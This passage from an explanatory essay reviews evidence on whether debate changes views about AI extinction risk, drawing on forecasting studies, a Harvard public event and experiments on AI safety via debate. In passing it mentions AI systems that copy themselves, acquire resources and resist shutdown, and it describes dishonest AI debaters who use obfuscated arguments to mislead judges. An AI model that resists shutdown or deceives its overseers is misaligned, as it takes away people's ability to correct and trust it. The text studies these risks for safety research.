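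| Mean, start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean, end | 0.46% | 23.8% |

The medians moved slightly closer together, but persuasion explains little of this. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had responded to AI risk more strongly than they expected in the months after OpenAI released GPT-4. One of those three went from 60% to 30%. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, which is the clearest sign that an argument or new information from the project had an effect. A fifth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of one, and the sixth gave no reason. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, excluding one who corrected a typing error. The sceptics' mean fell, moving further from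 the concerned group's original position.

### A small shared crux and larger separate ones

The best shared crux was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations, so a positive finding would worry them. A negative finding would reassure the concerned group because years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing. Even so, learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by only about 5% in expectation, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48.

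Individual participants did have questions whose answers would change their forecasts a lot. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who starts with a forecast of 25% and thinks a question has a 20% chance of a positive answer. That answer would lower the forecast to 6.2%, and a negative one would raise it to 29.7%. For at least half of each group, the project found a question about this informative or more so.

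However, the two groups' best questions were mostly different, as the critic of double crux had predicted. The concerned participants' top cruxes tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. A breakthrough in alignment research might greatly reassure someone whose forecast is 25%, but a forecast of 0.12% has little room to fall.

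One highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The organisers thought this was probably because a trusted colleague's change of mind would signal surprising new evidence, though deference to one's social group could produce the same result. If the organisers are right, persuading one respected person could matter more than the change in that person's own forecast suggests.

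### Why the gap remained

The organisers considered four explanations. They found moderate evidence against the first, that participants had engaged too little or misunderstood each other. Participants had put in between 25 and 100 hours, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, during the project and in later surveys. This is the most important result for Soares's thesis. More explanation should help if misunderstanding is the main obstacle, but these participants still disagreed by a factor of more than 100 after they understood each other.

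The second explanation, that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030, accounted for little of the gap, at least on the questions the project examined. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress, which people often argue about, were not strong cruxes. One possible reason is that experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had often agreed about short-term developments while disagreeing about extinction. By the earlier arithmetic, a question on which two people already agree can't be expected to bring them together.

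The third explanation, different expectations about the longer term, had much more support. Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of work by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

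The two groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40% for a set of severe outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. Part of the original dispute was therefore about timing. The strict definition of catastrophe explains less of it, since the medians were still 1% and 32% when the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100.

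People can disagree about the risk and still agree on what to do. Several sceptics considered their own estimates alarmingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that policies should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying is 1% or 25%. People who agree on that have less to gain from settling which number is right. The number matters more to someone choosing between work on AI and work on another serious threat.

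The last explanation was that the groups had different worldviews. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the history of species that died out after a more intelligent one appeared, such as large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps. A reader could accept both starting points and still not know how much weight to give each.

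These differences also show why Aumann's agreement theorem doesn't guarantee that such groups will converge. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the theorem's assumption of identical priors as particularly problematic in practice. The obstacles to sharing data can also prevent people's honest probabilities from becoming common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. The 2023 participants did exchange forecasts, but they began with different views of how the world works, and each group doubted the kind of reasoning the other relied on.

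### How far the result extends

The sample was small, and the organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly. The Institute's funder, Open Philanthropy, suggested many of the concerned participants, and others came from the effective altruism community, so the concerned group may not represent everyone who worries about AI. The organisers also looked for collaborative people, which should have made persuasion easier than in a random sample. The concerned group, however, spent well under half as much time on the project as the sceptics. The study had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how the forecasts would have moved over those two months if the participants had never met.

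The project also tested a different dispute from the one between Soares and researchers such as Christiano. Most of the sceptics were generalists who doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe this century. Alignment researchers share more technical knowledge and might find better cruxes, although the conversations between Karnofsky and Soares and between Ngo and Yudkowsky give only modest grounds for hope.

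Scientists in other fields report somewhat more change in beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of 29 scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars rarely abandoned their original theory, but they often came to understand when each side's prediction held. Much of the difference may be because many of them could run a study and see the result, unlike people forecasting a catastrophe decades away. But recollections of changing one's mind are also a less precise measure than forecasts recorded before and after.

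### Whether events have been more persuasive

By mid-2025, some of the questions from the 2022 tournament had been resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 of the 172 in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). Both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Across four measures of that progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from the superforecasters. For an AI gold medal at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

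Based on that olympiad question alone, an observer who started at even odds on which group forecasts better would move to almost 4 to 1 in favour of the experts. Across all the questions, however, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, partly because both had been too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts' forecasts for hydrogen made with renewable electricity and for carbon capture were further off. The Institute also found essentially no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, so neither concerned participants nor sceptics can use these scores to show that more accurate forecasters tend to agree with them about AI.

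The scores measure how the old forecasts turned out, not whether the outcomes changed anyone's mind. The better evidence about persuasion is still from 2023, when half of the concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to public events, and at most two described anything like an argument from the project. The events made these participants less worried because they involved society's response to AI rather than AI's abilities.

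Surprising progress on benchmarks may affect the sceptics less than it seems it should, because they already expected very capable AI this century and many questions about capabilities had been weak cruxes for them. Evidence that an AI can copy itself and resist shutdown would be closer to what they said would change their minds. Most of the 2023 questions should have answers by 2030, but the organisers leave open how much to trust the group that proves right about 2030 on what will happen by 2100.

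## What debate does for onlookers and judges

Unlike double crux, which is meant for two people who are each willing to change their mind, debate is meant for a third person. It can therefore be worthwhile even if Soares is right that disputants rarely change their views.

Onlookers' time also counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two researchers each spend 20 hours on an exchange and 500 people each spend two hours reading it. The researchers have spent 40 hours and the readers 1,000, so the value of the exchange depends mostly on what it does for the readers.

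### Readers of the takeoff exchange

Rafael Harth, a LessWrong user, polled readers of a log in which Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed takeoff speed. Thirty-five people rated where they stood before reading the log and where they stood after, on a scale from 1 (agreeing with Christiano) to 9 (agreeing with Yudkowsky). The median rose from 5 to 7 and the mean from 5.2 to 6.06, a shift towards Yudkowsky. Harth posted the poll in the comments under the log, so most respondents presumably had to recall their earlier views from memory.

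The Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports how a forecast on the site Metaculus changed after the debate. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The forecasters' estimate of the chance of this fell by about 4% after the debate, to 69%. If that means percentage points, they treated the debate as evidence of only about 1.2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour.

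One commenter found the poll result unsurprising because Yudkowsky had made many arguments, including a long commentary on an essay by Christiano, while Christiano had made almost none and had mainly been trying to find a bet. Another commenter said that people predictably move towards the thesis of any book they read.

People who reason well shouldn't do this. Suppose a reader who is 50% confident in a claim expects a strong case to raise that to 70% and a weak one to lower it to 30%, and thinks the two equally likely. The average is still 50%. A reader who is sure of ending up at 60% should be at 60% already. So a case can contain good new arguments and still count against its author's view, if the reader had expected better ones. One reader thought they would have reacted to Yudkowsky's arguments this way if they had reasoned carefully.

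The poll doesn't show that Harth's respondents reasoned badly, since they had all read the same log and a good case would move most of them in the same direction. To show that the amount of argument was responsible, someone would need to poll readers of many exchanges and find that they usually moved towards whoever argued more. The poll also measures only persuasion, and nobody can yet say whether the respondents moved towards the truth, because neither kind of doubling has happened.

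The debate convinced the Astral Codex Ten writer that one specific argument deserved less weight: Yudkowsky's analogy to the sudden jump in abilities between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano had replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their use of technology, whereas AI developers select for usefulness all the time. A nine-point scale would not record that kind of progress.

### Newcomers and experts at a public event

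In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Soares presented its case to about 180 people at Harvard in March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares (2026) describe how the audience responded in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

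Attendees estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, if companies can develop it largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares compared the survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them.

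| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their answers the most. Self-described experts hardly changed theirs, and the fall among them comes from two people. If an expert who changes their answer is equally likely to go up or down, both would go down a quarter of the time, so the fall is weak evidence that the event reassured experts.

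Before the event, familiarity had no significant relationship with people's estimates, but afterwards those who knew more tended to give lower ones. Perhaps the experts had already taken these arguments into account, so hearing them again would change little. That would be close to Soares's 2023 thesis, though applied to listeners rather than disputants. Kestin and Soares suggest instead that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, such as the argument that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human data. If so, some newcomers may have changed their estimates because they could not yet judge the replies. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

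The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 57% of the matched attendees already put the risk at 40% or higher, whereas the median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. Some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. It had no comparison group and no follow-up to show whether the change lasted.

### MIRI's turn to the public

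The book followed a communications strategy that MIRI published in 2024. According to an outside commentary, *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, MIRI wants to stop AGI research entirely. It doesn't expect to succeed but considers this the least hopeless option. Alignment researchers could not stop the research by agreeing among themselves, so MIRI has to persuade policymakers and the public. That need is enough to explain both the strategy and the book, so their coming after Soares's 2023 post does not show that the post led to either.

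The old disagreements persist when researchers speak to the public. The commentator worried that if MIRI tells people alignment is nearly impossible while other researchers call it achievable, the two messages will largely cancel out and outsiders will have an excuse to ignore both. The commentator therefore wanted MIRI to spend more effort talking to the rest of the field.

One reply, which weakens this argument, is that people's views on government action depend on more than their estimate of the risk. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely may expect government involvement to make it more likely, and someone who thinks it is fairly unlikely may still want governments to end a race between developers.

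### AI systems that argue before a judge

Harth's poll and the Harvard survey could not measure whether people moved towards the truth. Researchers can measure this when they already know the answer to a question, and some have done so because they hope to use debate to supervise AI. Shah and Collman argued about this method, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed for tasks too complicated for a human to judge directly.

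Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both systems to win. If the question is where to go on holiday, one system might propose Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If the first system now switches to Hawaii, it loses. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that this would be unnatural in a human discussion, where both sides learn from each other. Their version of debate penalises changing one's mind, which double crux is designed to encourage.

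The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose a dishonest debater gives a false count of the prime numbers below 1,048,576 (2^20). The judge cannot count them all, but the honest debater can ask for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the two add up to the false total, at least one must be wrong, and the honest debater picks a half with a wrong count. After 20 steps, only one number is left, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

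In theory, a judge working with a single AI system can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check, while a judge watching a debate with perfect play on both sides can settle any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and is believed to be much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and leave it to experiments to test whether lying really is harder when the judges are human.

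The honest debater wins the prime number game by knowing which half of the count is false. In other arguments, it may be impossible to find out which part is false. A dishonest debater makes a long, complicated argument, and the honest one has no short reply. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) credits Barnes and Christiano with identifying this problem of "obfuscated arguments" in 2020.

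*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a case in which the dishonest debater divides a problem into many parts and gets exactly one wrong, but neither debater has enough computing power to find out which. If there are 100 parts and the judge can check only one, an honest debater who has to guess will expose the error 1% of the time. The paper proposes that the second debater estimate the probability that each part is right instead of having to find the mistake.

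Readers of long theoretical arguments about AGI have a similar problem. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration distrusted arguments with many steps. This is reasonable for someone who can't check each step, but it means they would also distrust a long argument that was sound.

### Experiments with judges who already had a view

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after an exchange with AI. In some sessions, two AI systems argued opposite sides. In others, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was correct about half the time.

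In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison using unfamiliar topics in science and technology. About half of their judges started with a false general belief about the topic, and each judge saw only one exchange. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments before and after the exchange.

| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
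|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, all | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| COVID-19, mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| COVID-19, sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Science and technology | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate improved accuracy in both experiments, even though many judges began with a mistaken view. Its advantage over a single adviser is less certain for some groups. Among the COVID-19 sceptics, the difference in final accuracy was not statistically significant. In the science experiment, the judges who saw a debate started ten points lower, so they had more room to improve, and they finished only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing.

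In the COVID-19 experiment, judges who started with the right answer and then heard a single adviser argue for the wrong one gave up their correct view about half the time. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose about twice as much with a single adviser as with a debate. These results are a reason for caution about the Harvard event, where attendees also became more confident and Kestin and Soares took this as a sign that the attendees had updated their beliefs. Kestin raised counterarguments there, but nobody tried to win the audience over to the other side.

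These experiments are about judges, and they neither confirm nor refute Soares's claim about disputants, because the debaters were AI systems with assigned positions and could not be persuaded. The questions had known answers, and in the COVID-19 experiment the debaters could cite published sources. Judges of a dispute about AGI have much less to check the arguments against.

Human judges are expensive, so developers would like AI models to do some of the judging. Carro and colleagues tested judge models weaker than the debaters and found mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

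Combining the views of several human judges worked better. When Carro and colleagues pooled judges' votes and gave more weight to the confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the judges read a debate to 65.3% after. Discussion among the judges did not help. In the groups that discussed the debate, individual accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

Harth's respondents found the poll in a public comment thread, where some had probably read other people's reactions before they answered. Asking readers for one rating before they read the log, and another after the log but before the comments, would show how much of the change in ratings came from the debate itself.
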